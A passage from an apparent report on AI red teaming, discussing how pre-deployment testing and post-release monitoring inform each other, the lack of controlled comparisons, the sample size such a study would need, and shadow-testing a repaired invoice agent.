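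Testing before deployment and monitoring after it also provide material for each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests on cases that users had flagged and a simulation that uses traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. A deployer can likewise turn each failure found in monitoring into a test case for the next version. Ren and colleagues want testing throughout development, and cite work by Lucaj and colleagues that extends it to monitoring after release.

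### Comparing tested and untested systems

A controlled comparison would randomly assign similar applications to be red teamed or released without red teaming, then count failures in both groups the same way. The interviews in China, Microsoft's accounts of its own work, Singapore's case reports and the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined have no comparison group. They can show that testing finds faults and sometimes changes a product, but not how many failures would have occurred without it.

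Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of untested applications have a serious failure in their first year and testing reduces this to 20 per cent, the same one-third cut as in the example of the three shares. Researchers would need about 290 applications in each group, or 580 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few companies have that many applications, and some of those that do would not agree to release half of them untested.

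The wholesaler can measure by itself what the repairs achieve on current data. It can run the original agent and the repaired one in shadow on the same incoming invoices, without risking any money, and compare their errors. It would still not know how much of the improvement to credit to the red team, since the developers might have found some of the faults anyway. Before showing the developers the red team's report, it could ask them to list the faults they already planned to repair.
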